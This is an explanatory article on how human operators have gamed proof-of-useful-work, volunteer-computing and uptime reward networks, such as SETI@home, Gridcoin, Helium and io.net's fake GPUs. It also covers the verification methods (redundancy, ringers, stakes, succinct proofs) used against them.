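# How participants gamed proof-of-useful-work and uptime reward schemes

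## What reward networks pay for and how cheating comes to light

A reward network is a system that pays outside participants, usually in its own digital token, for resources or work they say they supplied. The resource may be disk space, time on a graphics processor (GPU), wireless coverage from a radio, or a machine that stays switched on. Each registered machine or device is a node, and the person or firm that controls one or more nodes is an operator. The network has no inspectors to check equipment in person, so it relies on evidence sent over the internet, often by the operator it is paying. Some operators have found ways to produce the evidence without supplying the resource. Gaming means collecting rewards without supplying what the network meant to buy, whether or not the operator broke a rule or a law.

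The industry calls most of these systems "decentralized physical infrastructure networks", or DePIN. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges*, trace the term to the analytics firm Messari in 2022. Andrew and Ballandies (2025), in *Are you a DePIN?*, propose three tests for membership: suppliers, customers and the party running the service must be distinct groups; suppliers must earn tokens; and they must earn them by contributing physical equipment. SETI@home, which ran on volunteers' idle computers, fails the second test, and Bitcoin fails the first because its miners are themselves the service. "Reward network" is a wider term that includes some blockchains that would fail the first test, as Bitcoin does.

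### Why the tokens come before the customers

A new wireless network can't sell anything until it has radios, but nobody will install them until it has customers. Andrew and Ballandies call this the cold-start problem. Tokens offer a way round it because people will accept them for what they might be worth later, before any customer has paid. Chiu, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *DePIN*, describe this as shifting future earnings to the present. Fortune (2022) reported that one early host on Helium, a wireless network, installed a single radio in early 2021 and made around $16,000 in a month.

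The same arrangement invites false claims. In an ordinary business, customers soon complain if a supplier delivers nothing, but a new reward network may have no customers to complain. Chiu and colleagues add that participants become more willing to supply false data in proportion to the reward. They assert this without measuring it, though it is probably true.

Many networks have paid out of a fixed pool: so many tokens per hour or per month, which the network divides among nodes according to a score. From June 2024 io.net, which rents out other people's GPUs, credited suppliers hourly on a preset schedule, with 95% of each hour's tokens going to GPUs and 5% to ordinary processors, as io.net's *Block Rewards* sets out. A second io.net page with the same title, *Block Rewards*, gives a worked example. A device with a score of 8,150, on a network whose GPU scores total 115 million, takes 8,150/115,000,000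 of a pool of 8 million, or about 567. (The page prints 569.)

Suppose a pool of 1,000 tokens a day and 100 honest nodes with equal scores, each earning 10. An operator now registers 25 nodes that do not exist. There are 125 claims on the pool and each earns 8. The cheat collects 200 tokens, and the honest nodes have lost exactly 200 between them. The network's accounts look the same as the day before, since it still paid out 1,000. In general, if honest nodes have total score H and false ones F, the false claims take F/(H+F) of the pool, all of it from honest participants. Helium's documentation makes the same point from the other side: in Helium's *Denylist Beta*, tokens denied to dishonest radios go to the honest ones. (Both schemes are on their way out. In io.net's account of its successor, *Introducing the Incentive Dynamic Engine*, rewards follow revenue from customers, and The Defiant's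 *io.net to Burn Up to 12M Tokens as Network Closes $8M Deal* dates the launch to June 2026. A 2026 Helium proposal provides for retiring its coverage rewards, according to the third-party site HeliumGeek.)

Economists call a contest in which entrants share a fixed prize in proportion to effort a Tullock contest. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026) shows that when anyone can enter, participants' total spending rises until it equals the value of the prize. Honest suppliers then only just cover their costs. A cheat whose nodes cost almost nothing still profits, and a one-fifth cut in everyone's income, as in the example above, is enough to push honest suppliers out.

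### Proof of useful work, strict and loose

"Proof of useful work" has a narrow technical meaning and a broad commercial one. The narrow meaning builds on proof of work, a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve and almost none to check. Dwork and Naor proposed such puzzles in 1992 to deter junk email. Bitcoin later used them to decide who adds the next block of transactions and collects the reward. Solving the puzzle has no other use. In a strict proof of useful work, the computation that secures the blockchain also produces a result that is useful outside it.

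Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, set three requirements for proof of useful work: someone must be willing to pay for the result, the method must waste little compared with doing the task in the ordinary way, and nobody should be able to fool the checker with less work than an honest participant does. Useful problems tend to make bad puzzles, for two reasons given by Amar and Zilpa (2018) in *Incentive-based integration of useful work into blockchains*. A puzzle needs a firm minimum effort for every instance, which real problems rarely have, and a participant could submit a problem whose answer he already knows and "solve" it at once. The first formal attempt, by Ball and colleagues in 2017, required so much extra computation per useful answer that they withdrew the claim of usefulness a year later.

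Komargodski and colleagues chose matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in running AI models. The miner picks two matrices, A and B. The protocol derives noise matrices E and F from those inputs and a fresh random seed, and the miner computes (A+E)(B+F). The noise has a simple structure (low rank, r), so removing it takes on the order of n²r steps, compared with n³ for ordinary multiplication of n-by-n matrices. The miner can therefore recover the true product AB with little extra work. The proof comes from the intermediate values of the calculation, which is meant to rule out shortcuts. If their hardness conjecture holds, a miner who picks matrices full of zeros must do as much work as one who picks any others.

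This is good for security but a problem for usefulness, since the zeros earn the same reward. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) examined Pearl, a live blockchain that uses this construction, and found that it checks whether the multiplication is correct but not where the matrices came from. Basu looked at 8,012 workers in one mining pool, with about 21% of the network's computing power. The dominant mining program appeared to contain no code for AI inference (running a trained model) and to fill its matrices from random seeds. When Basu ran it for about eight hours, the pool accepted 10,683 submissions and paid out.

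Basu's evidence shows that a miner who does no AI work still gets paid. It doesn't establish Basu's broader conclusion that the whole network produces no useful AI computation, because it leaves four-fifths of the network unsampled and relies partly on a search for tell-tale text in the program, a method Basu concedes is not conclusive. Pass, who wrote while consulting for Pearl's developer, argues that with enough demand for the token and low overheads, the rewards would act as a rebate on AI computing and so increase its supply. This is a model of long-run equilibrium, so a few weeks of data from a new network can't refute it. But usefulness in the model depends on prices, and by Pass's illustrative figures a miner who skips the useful part avoids roughly 23% of the computation. In a wider review, *SoK*, Dikshit, Emami and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 designs and judged proof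 of useful work less useful than expected.

Loosely defined, proof of useful work is any scheme that pays people who can show they supplied computation or another resource with value outside the network. Storage networks such as Filecoin, coverage networks such as Helium and GPU rental networks all qualify, whether or not the work secures a blockchain. Andrew and Ballandies list "Proof of Useful Work" among the names people used for the whole sector before "DePIN" caught on. Most documented gaming involves schemes of this looser kind.

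An uptime reward pays a node for being reachable, whether or not anyone uses it. Under io.net's hourly scheme, a device had to show five hours of good uptime, among other conditions, and faced another test at the end of each reward period. Aethir, another computing network, pays separately for availability and completed work, and its *Rewards For Cloud Host* puts the split at half for each. Aethir's *Proof of Capacity and Delivery* says the network pays idle machines so that capacity is ready when demand jumps. This is a sensible aim, and electricity grids pay for standby capacity too.

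### Four things a payer may want to know

A payer may want to know whether a resource exists, whether it was used as claimed, whether the result is correct, and whether anyone needed that result.

A hypothetical network pays one token an hour for every registered GPU machine that is online. Every fifteen minutes its server sends each machine a short message, and a machine that replies counts as online. Mara registers one machine and collects 24 tokens a day. The payer can infer from the replies only that some device answers at Mara's address, and that device could be an old laptop rather than the GPU machine she registered.

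Even if a better test proved that Mara's GPU was really there, the network could still pay for a machine that was of little use to customers. The GPU may be busy all day with her own video editing, leaving little capacity for a customer who had rented it, but the machine would still reply to the quarter-hourly checks on time. If it does run a customer's job, the answer may be wrong, and the checks wouldn't detect that. It could also sit ready and fully working for a year without a single customer, and the network would have paid 8,760 tokens for something nobody asked for. In that last case Mara has cheated no one, because she supplied exactly what the rule asked for, and any mistake lies in what the network chose to buy.

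Demirel (2026), in *Proof of Demand Is Not Proof of Work*, makes similar distinctions for the strict kind of scheme, asking whether the computation took place, whether it was part of a job that someone requested, and whether the requester was independent of the worker. Demirel locates the real gap at the third question, because operators can engage in self-dealing, which means acting as their own customers to collect rewards meant for serving real ones.

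### Fraud, rule-breaking and permitted optimisation

Fraud is deception for gain, and a court decides whether it occurred. Rule-breaking is a breach of the network's own terms and may carry no legal consequence. Permitted optimisation is earning more within the rules. Buying a better antenna for a Helium radio is optimisation, and *What is Helium Network Gaming?*, a guide from the hardware maker RAKwireless, says plainly that it isn't gaming. Spoofing is reporting a false property of a node, such as a Helium radio's location. Helium's documentation lists misstated locations among its grounds for exclusion. It also lists amplifiers, so whether an owner may strengthen a radio's signal depends on the method.

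It is harder to say whether Pearl's miners are gaming the scheme. They break no rule of the protocol, whose designers openly let miners choose their own inputs. They also help secure the blockchain, so they are gaming the scheme only if the reward is meant to pay for the AI computation Pearl advertises, which many of them do not supply, based on Basu's evidence.

### False identities, deposits and checkers

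A Sybil attack is one operator posing as many independent participants. The name comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which examines systems that rely on redundancy, giving the same task to several participants and comparing their answers. If one operator controls all of those participants, matching answers don't show that the result is correct. The paper shows that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions Douceur considered unrealistic. Where a network pays per node, the operator also earns money from each fake node, as happened with the 25 phantom nodes.

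A common deterrent is stake, money a participant deposits and can lose if caught cheating. Taking this money is called slashing. In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, Qazi (2026) calculates how large the penalty for cheating must be. Δ is the gain from cheating in one period, and ε is how much cheating raises the chance of failing an audit above the rate at which honest operators fail by accident. Cheating is unprofitable only if the penalty (slashed stake plus future rewards lost through a worse standing) is at least Δ/ε for the most tempting form of cheating available.

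In a made-up example where cheating gains $10 and raises the failure rate from 2% to 12%, ε is 0.10 and the penalty must be at least $100. If cheating doesn't raise the failure rate, no deposit is large enough to deter it under a simple pass-or-fail audit. Large penalties also hurt honest participants who are wrongly marked as cheats, an error called a false flag. In this example, an honest operator fails 2% of audits and so loses an average of $2 a period.

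A validator is a participant paid to check or score the work of others. Aethir calls its validators Checkers, and they test every fifteen minutes whether machines are available. Validators have their own interests, and one may even be the operator under inspection, using a false name. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the settings it models, there is generally no payment rule that resists such collusion. Networks therefore have to restrict who may join or trust somebody.

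### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what outsiders know about cheating begins with public ledgers, the shared records of blockchain transactions. Anyone can use them to count claims, trace payments, and notice patterns such as forty radios tied to one account that all report a location in the middle of an ocean. But the ledger records only the location an operator reported, so outsiders have to infer whether a radio was ever there. RAKwireless noted that flagrant cheats were easy to spot in Helium's data but that false positives remained possible.

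Network operators publish their own records. Nova Labs, formerly Helium, Inc., kept a public list of excluded radios after a community vote in January 2022. Its chief executive had called for the vote in a statement that RAKwireless transcribed. He wrote that by December gaming had grown enough to put honest hosts at material risk, that the detection scripts had made mistakes that hurt some good installations, and that the list was "extraordinarily effective". The admission of error is the most credible part, since it ran against the company's interest. The company gave no figures for the other claims, and it was seeking a mandate to keep excluding people. An operator has reason to overstate cheating when it wants new powers and to understate it when it wants customers and a firm token price. Operators can also have an honest reason for secrecy. In the same vote, the community was asked whether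 to publish the list at all, since cheats might study it and adapt.

Governance proposals, the public documents in which participants suggest changes to a network's rules, are often more specific. Helium's official repository includes one from April 2024 titled "Closing Gaming Loopholes Within the MOBILE Network". Such a proposal is good evidence that its writers believed a loophole existed, but weaker evidence of how many people used it.

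Academic measurement is more careful, but much of the theory comes from people with a stake in the sector. Qazi works at the investment firm Volt Capital, and several of Milionis's co-authors hold positions at a16z crypto. Journalists report the memorable cases. Fortune's example of a $16,000 month shows what drew people in but is little evidence of what a typical host earned. Some items that look like journalism are paid for, such as The Defiant's piece on io.net, which is labelled "Sponsored".

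All of these sources count only the cheating that somebody detected. Suppose a network has 100,000 nodes, 5,000 of them false, and its detector catches 60% of the false ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector would flag 3,950 nodes, about a fifth fewer than the true number of false ones, and nearly a quarter of those flagged would belong to honest people. An outsider who sees only the total can't work out either fact. If next year's total is twice as high, the cause may be more cheating or a better detector.

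## Checking that a computation was done

Volunteer computing projects dealt with false claims of work years before anyone offered tokens for it. SETI@home, which began in 1999, sent recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope to home computers, which used their spare processing time to search the recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. The project paid nothing, but volunteers earned credit for each finished piece, or work unit, and the most productive appeared on a public ranking page. Some volunteers cheated to gain credit and move up the ranking.

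### Cheating for a place on a ranking page

Biersdorfer (2001), in *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, reported that cheats appeared to have tampered with fewer than 1% of SETI@home's work units. Yet David Anderson, the project's director, estimated that in some months half of its resources had gone to catching them. But Britt and Lloyd (2001), in *SETI@home Hacked, Crypto-Jocks to the Rescue*, quote its chief scientist, Dan Werthimer, calling the cheats "a minor nuisance" and saying that 99.99% of volunteers were honest and the science had not suffered.

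These statements are more consistent than they first appear. If 0.01% of volunteers produced close to 1% of the work units, each claimed about a hundred times the average, which is plausible for people trying to top a ranking. The half that Anderson cited probably includes the cost of processing every unit several times, which he said the project did "for a variety of reasons". *SETI@home* (2025), the project's later account, lists overheated processors and software bugs as well as hacking among the causes of wrong results, so cheating was only part of the reason for the expense. But even if few people cheat, a project that can't tell in advance which results are false has to spread its checks over all of them.

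*Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) describes two altered versions of the SETI@home program. One did no computation and sent back bogus results. The other, an "optimized" version whose programmer may have thought it would help, returned outputs that looked normal but that the official program couldn't reproduce.

The project threw out cheats' work and cancelled their accounts, but they could sign up again under new names. It had a better defence against false discoveries. If a volunteer's machine reported a signal, Werthimer said, the staff would check the data themselves. Such reports would be rare, so checking them would take little work. This check did not catch volunteers who reported "nothing found" without analysing the data, and nearly every honest report was also "nothing found".

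Rosetta@home, a protein-folding project, gave each task to only one machine. In December 2005 its top-ranked participant suddenly had an implausibly high credit total, and the maintainer of a statistics site complained in the message-board thread *BIG credit problem! User has a zillion credits!* (2005). Some participants joked about cheating, while others pointed out that a cheat would have chosen a believable number. The project's administrator removed the machine and said he thought a bug had caused the total. One participant, who had already stopped contributing and said he would return when the statistics were fair, wrote that anyone who inflated claims by only 20 or 30% would be undetectable.

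In a parallel thread, *Set quorum to 2 WU to avoid cheating*, a participant, GHz, asked the project to send every task to two machines. Another participant replied that there was no evidence of cheating, that the machine's benchmark (a speed test used to calculate credit) was wrong, and that second copies would waste computing power. A third posted one machine's records, which showed nearly 5,000 credits for about twelve hours of processing, and said he could find many more like it.

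Neither thread establishes that anyone cheated. The project used only one copy of each task, so it had nothing to compare a claim with, and a faulty benchmark would produce much the same record as a small deliberate overclaim. The dispute was also about the amount of credit, not the scientific results. One volunteer said inflated credits didn't bother him as long as nobody was "cheating the science". Inflated credits do matter on a reward network, because its credits are money.

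### Giving the same task to several machines

Many volunteer projects, including SETI@home and Rosetta@home, ran on a common platform called BOINC, which can automatically have more than one volunteer do the same work and compare the results. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes the procedure, which treats everything except the project's own servers as unreliable and possibly malicious. The server creates a work unit and sends copies to different volunteers' machines. If the results agree, it keeps one as the official answer and credits both volunteers. If they disagree, or a machine crashes or misses its deadline, the server sends a copy to another volunteer, repeating this until results agree.

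Even honest results may differ slightly. Processors round numbers in different ways, and the differences build up over a long calculation, so SETI@home accepted two results that fell within a set tolerance. (AI models raise the same difficulty in a harder form.)

Sending every task to two machines halves a project's capacity. *BOINC* (2019) describes adaptive replication, in which the server counts how many results in a row from each machine have matched another participant's. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that machine's tasks, and fewer as the count rises. SETI@home still duplicated occasional tasks sent to trusted machines, and any machine that failed a check had to requalify for the reduced checking. Adaptive replication lowers the average from two copies per task to little more than one.

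Douceur pointed out that redundancy fails when the same person controls both copies. Suppose a network assigns two copies of each task at random, and one operator holds 10% of the nodes. Both copies will go to that operator's nodes for 1% of all tasks (0.1 × 0.1). The nodes can then return the same invented answer, and the network will pay for both. Belenkiy and colleagues give the general limit as gᵐ, where g is the colluders' share of participants and m is the number of copies. A third copy would cut the figure to 0.1% but increase the computation by half.

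The operator can also have its nodes compare their task lists. It can then fake only the tasks for which it holds both copies and do the other 90% honestly, and no comparison of answers will expose it. One remedy is to vary the number of copies, as Golle and Stubblebine proposed for commercial projects in *Distributed Computing with Payout*. Their scheme gives most tasks to one participant and some to two or more, so someone who holds two copies can't be sure there isn't a third.

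BOINC's use of different volunteers' machines helps only if each account belongs to a different person. Cheats on SETI@home could open new accounts, so a Sybil attack, in which one person runs several accounts, defeats this rule too.

Two cheats who aren't colluding may also submit matching answers by chance. In a search for large prime numbers, almost no candidates are prime, so a cheat who always answers "not prime" would usually get credit, as *BOINC* acknowledges. Belenkiy and colleagues suggest asking for a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the intermediate steps along with the answer. A participant who skipped the steps can't guess the hash. An operator with two nodes can still do the work once and submit it twice, or submit the same false hash from both.

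### Hidden test tasks

A payer can also mix in hidden test tasks whose answers it already knows. Computer scientists call these "ringers", and companies that pay for labelled data call them "gold questions". In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) devised ringers for searches such as finding an encryption key. The payer divides the possible keys among participants, and only one participant's share contains the right key, so the others can report "not found" without searching and be correct.

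To prevent this, the payer picks a few keys at random from each share, computes their outputs, and adds these to the list of targets. The participant must report every key whose output is on the list. Since the planted targets, called ringers, look the same as the real one, the only reliable way to find them all is to search the whole share. The payer can also vary the number of ringers, because a participant who knew the number could stop after finding the last one.

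A participant who skips 10% of the work has a 0.9 chance of passing each test. The chance of passing 10 tests is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, and the chance of passing 50 is about 0.5%. The payer needs 29 tests for a 95% chance of catching someone who skips 10% of the work, and 299 tests for someone who skips 1%.

These figures assume that participants can't tell tests from real tasks, which is difficult to arrange. *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations* (Szajda, Lawson and Owen, 2003) compares two searches for an encryption key. If the payer has a message in both plain and encrypted form, it can make ringers easily. If it has only the encrypted text, participants look for any key that produces readable text, so to make ringers the payer must find other keys that happen to do so. Finding them may take more computation than running every task twice.

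Their second example is a search for the shortest route through a set of cities. The payer could plant routes of length 100 and ask participants to report them. But a participant who keeps finding shorter routes will realise that 100 is arbitrary, and can report the planted routes while withholding the shorter ones.

Szajda and colleagues solve this by taking the tests from the job itself. The payer first sends a small share of the tasks to two participants each, then uses the best results that both confirm as ringers for everyone else. They calculate that a first batch containing 2% of the tasks is virtually certain to include at least 100 of the 10,000 best results. To keep the ringers hidden, the payer must ask for "any route shorter than X" rather than list exact lengths. The method uses far less computing than full redundancy, but each job takes at least twice as long because the tasks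 go out in two waves.

Simulations that use random numbers are easier to test. The payer runs the simulation itself with one random seed (a starting value), then sends the participant that seed along with many others. The participant has to return a result for each seed without knowing which one the payer can check.

Anderson told Biersdorfer that ringers help verify that a machine did all its work but don't guarantee a correct answer. A faulty machine could find every ringer and still corrupt the result that mattered.

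A project cannot hide a test in a calculation where each step starts from the previous result. Szajda and colleagues' example is the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), whose volunteers look for primes of the form 2ᴾ−1. The classic primality test starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after division by the candidate. For 2⁷−1, or 127, the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0, and the final zero means that 127 is prime. A candidate near the current limit of the search needs more than 100 million steps.

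One proposal for such work is to cut each calculation into segments and share, say, four calculations among five participants. In each segment, two participants run the same calculation, and the payer reshuffles the assignments before the next segment. Each participant has a 40% chance of being checked in any segment, so one who cheats in all five segments of a job gets caught 92% of the time. This adds 25% more computing, compared with 100% for running every calculation twice. But someone who cheats in only one segment escapes detection 60% of the time, and the next participant then starts from the false value.

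### How much checking is enough

A payer doesn't have to catch every fake as long as cheating earns less than honest work on average. Suppose a job pays 1.00, honest work costs 0.60 and faking it costs 0.05. The network detects a fake with probability p, then withholds the payment and takes the worker's stake of S.

An honest operator earns 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40. A cheat expects (1−p) × 1.00 − pS − 0.05, which simplifies to 0.95 − p(1+S). Cheating therefore pays less than honest work when

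p(1+S) > 0.55.

A cheat saves 0.55 by not doing the work. To make cheating unprofitable, the network must detect more than 55% of fakes if there is no stake, but only a little over 5% with a stake of 10. This is the same rule as in Qazi's framework, where the gain is 0.55 and the penalty is the lost payment plus the stake.

The same condition shows where redundancy is weak. If an operator with 10% of the nodes fakes every task, its results will be checked against an honest copy 90% of the time, so even without a stake it earns only 0.05 per job, against 0.40 for honest work. At half the nodes, the detection rate drops to 50%, and indiscriminate faking with no stake earns 0.45, more than honest work. If the operator fakes only the tasks for which it holds both copies, p is zero and no stake is large enough to deter it. The payer can counter this by rerunning some tasks itself even when the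 copies agree, a combination that Belenkiy and colleagues also analyse. With a stake of 10, rerunning slightly more than 5% of them would be enough.

Adaptive replication is riskier with paid participants for a similar reason. If a network checks a trusted machine's work only 2% of the time, the stake has to exceed 26.50. Volunteers have no stake, and losing trusted status hardly affects them because the burden of the extra copies falls on the project. That may be acceptable when nearly everyone wants to help, but in a paid network an operator could build up a good record so that it can fake work later.

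Belenkiy and colleagues use a stricter rule, because a payer rarely knows its contractors' costs. They set the fine so high that a cheat would earn nothing even if faking were free. If r is the reward and f the fine, this requires r(1−p) ≤ fp, or

f/r ≥ (1−p)/p.

At a detection rate of 5%, the fine must be 19 times the reward, where the earlier calculation gave 10. This calculation also accounts for lucky guesses, because a payer catches a fake only if it checks the answer and the answer is wrong. If the payer checks a tenth of all answers and "no signal" is correct 99% of the time, someone who always gives that answer is caught once in a thousand tasks, and the fine would have to be 999 times the reward. A fingerprint of the intermediate steps removes the advantage of guessing and lowers the fine to about ten times the reward.

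A fine works only if whoever pays for the computation can collect it. One scheme requires contractors to have enough accumulated credit, or a large enough deposit, to cover the fine before they receive a job. A high fine therefore shuts out honest newcomers with little money.

Two contractors hired to check each other also gain nothing by doing the work if each expects the other to give the same lazy answer. Belenkiy and colleagues propose paying a bounty to a contractor whose correct answer exposes a false one. Any bounty over 0.55 makes honest work the better choice at the prices above, provided nobody can guess the answer. A payer who doesn't know the costs should offer the full 1.00. The bounty has no effect on an operator who holds both copies.

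Honest operators' machines also produce wrong results. According to GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy*, about 1.5% of its classic tests gave wrong results even when the software reported no serious error. If a network checked every such job and took a stake of 10 for each wrong answer, an honest operator would lose 0.165 per job on average, about two-fifths of the 0.40 profit. If it checked only 5% of jobs, the loss would be less than 0.01. These losses rise with p(1+S), the same quantity that deters cheats, so a network has good reason not to set it far above the minimum needed for deterrence.

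### When a proof costs far less than the work

For most of its history, GIMPS ran every primality test twice and compared the last 64 bits of the final values, which a cheater could hardly guess. The second test took as long as the first and usually came about eight years later. In September 2025, GIMPS announced that it had finished double-checking every candidate smaller than a prime it had found seven and a half years earlier.

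In 2018 GIMPS adopted a different test, with an error check that catches almost all hardware faults. It kept double-checking results because program errors and forgeries were still possible. In September 2020 it introduced proofs based on work by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak. A volunteer's machine now produces a proof file during the test, and checking the file takes less than 0.5% of the work of running the test again. By April 2021 the proofs had made tens of thousands of future double-checks unnecessary, and GIMPS stopped handing out first-time tests of the old kind.

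The newer test consists mostly of repeated squaring. The volunteer starts with a number x, squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by the candidate, and reports the result y. To prove this, the volunteer also supplies z, the value halfway through. There are now two claims, that T/2 squarings lead from x to z and that another T/2 lead from z to y. Checking both in full would save nothing, so the checker draws a random number r and merges them into one claim, that T/2 squarings lead from xʳz to zʳy. If both original claims are true, so is the merged one. If either is false, the merged claim is very likely false as well, provided that the arithmetic meets a condition explained below. The two parties halve the claim again and again. About 27 rounds reduce 100 million squarings to one, which the checker does itself. (In practice, a hash replaces the checker's random choices,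 so the volunteer can prepare the whole proof alone.)

A volunteer could fake such a proof, although GIMPS's strategy page says that nobody can. *Certifying Giant Nonprimes* (Hoffmann, Hubáček, Pietrzak and colleagues, 2023) points out that Pietrzak's guarantee doesn't hold where it is easy to find a number, other than 1, that gives 1 when multiplied by itself a few times. In the arithmetic of these tests, −1 is such a number. A malicious volunteer could therefore produce a proof that a prime is not prime, with a fair chance that the project would accept it. The paper adds that people at GIMPS and at PrimeGrid, a similar project, knew this and used the proofs mainly to catch honest errors.

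Hoffmann and colleagues say the flaw doesn't make the test faster to run, so it is more useful to a saboteur who wants to hide a prime than to someone who wants credit without doing the work. They also designed a proof without the flaw, but it works only for Proth numbers (numbers of the form k·2ⁿ+1), which PrimeGrid tests. For the largest Proth prime known when they wrote, making and checking the proof takes about 1,341 times fewer multiplications than repeating the test. The proof file is about 102 megabytes, and the volunteer needs around 20 gigabytes of storage to produce it.

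Because a sound proof of this kind takes so little computation, a network could check every result and would not need stakes or second copies of the work. But the method only works for jobs that repeat one simple operation millions of times. General-purpose proofs can cover other kinds of programs, though Hoffmann and colleagues judged them too inefficient even for prime testing.

### Paying the wrong person for real work

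Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency in development since 2013, rewards people with coins for their BOINC credit. It relied on the BOINC projects to check results and looked up each participant's credit on a statistics website. In May 2017 its coins had a total market value of about $23 million.

Grothe, Niemann and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking and Fixing Gridcoin*, found that someone who had done no BOINC work could claim the coins for work another participant had done. Gridcoin's public ledger exposed the information that participants used to prove they owned a BOINC account, including 2,709 email addresses. The researchers tested the attack on their own two machines for about three weeks. One machine did BOINC work. The other did none, but the network accepted nine blocks from it and paid it 72.4 coins. Even perfect checks on the computation would not have caught this, because the work was real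 but a different participant had done it.

Grothe and colleagues proposed tying each BOINC identity to a cryptographic key. Participants would sign every claim with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key but not forge it. BOINC would need no changes. The researchers reported the flaws in September 2016, and Gridcoin's maintainers promised to fix them. According to the researchers, the maintainers implemented the changes incorrectly, introduced new problems and then stopped replying. After the researchers presented the paper in August 2017, other Gridcoin developers contacted them and appeared ready to fix the flaws in the next release. Gridcoin now warns that some publications on its list contain outdated statements.

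Nobody can tell whether anyone had used the flaw before. Participants' payment addresses and identifiers changed for ordinary reasons, such as joining a new project, so a change was not evidence of theft. Only the victims could have noticed a theft. Signatures would stop one participant from claiming another's work, but Gridcoin would still have to trust whoever ran the statistics website and the BOINC projects' servers, because they could change anyone's credit and therefore how many coins that person received.

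## Checking that machines and people are real and distinct

Gridcoin paid for computing that somebody had done, but a network that pays for idle capacity has no results to inspect, so it first has to check that the machines exist. In April 2024, the GPU rental network io.net concluded that it had about 12,000 real GPUs, after its public count had shown about 600,000.

### Fake GPUs on io.net

At the time io.net had no token, but early suppliers were hoping for an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens. The company also planned to pay suppliers for idle machines. It wanted them to recover the cost of their equipment in under a year and a half even if no customer ever hired it, according to notes from an early April question session that the community site IO Content Hub published.

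The notes also mention a recent "fake worker" incident, in which io.net's team sent heavy jobs to nodes it believed were fake and banned the ones that couldn't finish. This is a good way to test suspicious nodes, but io.net first had to identify them.

ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports that on 18 April io.net stressed that it would exclude virtual GPUs. At about the same time, some 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect, according to its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* covers the explanation he gave ten days later. Shadid described several days of "cat and mouse" in which his team tried to separate real devices from fake ones.

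io.net's new protections included a firewall, and some suppliers had to restart and update their software to reconnect. io.net took the snapshot for its first season of rewards on 25 April, before all of them had done so. GPUs that had not restarted and updated could no longer reach the service that recorded uptime. The displayed number of active GPUs fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000.

The 590,000 machines that disappeared from the display included real ones as well as fakes, so the drop alone doesn't show how many were fake. ABMedia reported that the clash of dates might affect genuine suppliers' rewards.

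Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that io.net ran tests and identified 120,000 "verified" nodes, but cheats had gamed that number too. Shadid, the CEO, settled on around 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and fit to work together in clusters. Two of the methods he described were selling virtualised GPUs and using leaked user IDs to make non-existent nodes appear on io.net's public display.

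Critics had questioned io.net's GPU supply before Shadid published his account. Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, pointed to conflicting GPU counts. *The real number of GPUs in io.net is a mystery?* (rargulati and Shkreli, 2024) put the number available at 320. This doesn't contradict Shadid's 12,000, because a GPU can be real and switched on without being available to a customer. When a post claimed that Shkreli might be launching a competing product, io.net's chief strategy officer, known as Hushky, replied with a hint that Shkreli had an ulterior motive.

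Hushky also conceded that the company had made mistakes, but said the network still served "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". If a compute hour means one GPU working for one hour, 12,000 GPUs could supply about 8.6 million of them in a 30-day month. Even if customers used 90,000 hours, that would be only about 1% of the genuine supply by the company's own figures.

Nearly everything known about the number of fakes comes from io.net, which had reason to blame attackers for a count it had displayed itself. Its admission that the "verified" figure was wrong is more credible, because it embarrassed the company. Either way, when io.net took the snapshot, it could not reliably check whether a claimed GPU existed. It went ahead with a second season of rewards on 1 May.

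### What a reply or a puzzle can show

Uptime schemes usually rely on a heartbeat, a short message by which a node reports that it is online. Sending one takes almost no computing, even if the sender claims to be an expensive GPU. If 100,000 nodes each report every fifteen minutes, they send about 111 messages a second, which one ordinary server could handle. An extra false node therefore costs almost nothing to run but earns the same reward as a real one.

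io.net now requires more than a heartbeat. As its help page *What is Proof-of-Work?* explains, each device must solve a puzzle every hour, searching for a number that produces a required pattern, such as a run of zeros. A fast processor finds one sooner. The test also checks that the device has as much memory as its owner reported, because two models can solve puzzles at similar speeds and still differ in memory. The puzzle normally loads the device for no more than 15 minutes an hour.

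The puzzle is solved by trial and error, so luck affects how long it takes. Suppose a GPU is tested 24 times a day, needs one minute on average, and has a limit of five minutes. It will still fail about 0.7% of its tests (e⁻⁵), or roughly one every six days. A GPU half as fast will fail about 8% (e⁻²·⁵), so it would usually pass any single test. Over a full day, the faster GPU has an 85% chance of passing every test, compared with about 13% for the slower one. A network will therefore produce many false flags if it treats one failure as proof of fraud, and miss many overstated claims if it relies on a single pass.

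Honest devices also fail for ordinary technical reasons. According to io.net's page, these include outdated drivers, and computers with more than three GPUs are likely to fail if they run Windows. The checking service has also failed. io.net's status page, *Previous incidents* (2024), records four outages of the puzzle service between late July and late September. During an outage, a network must either pay nodes it hasn't tested or withhold pay from honest ones.

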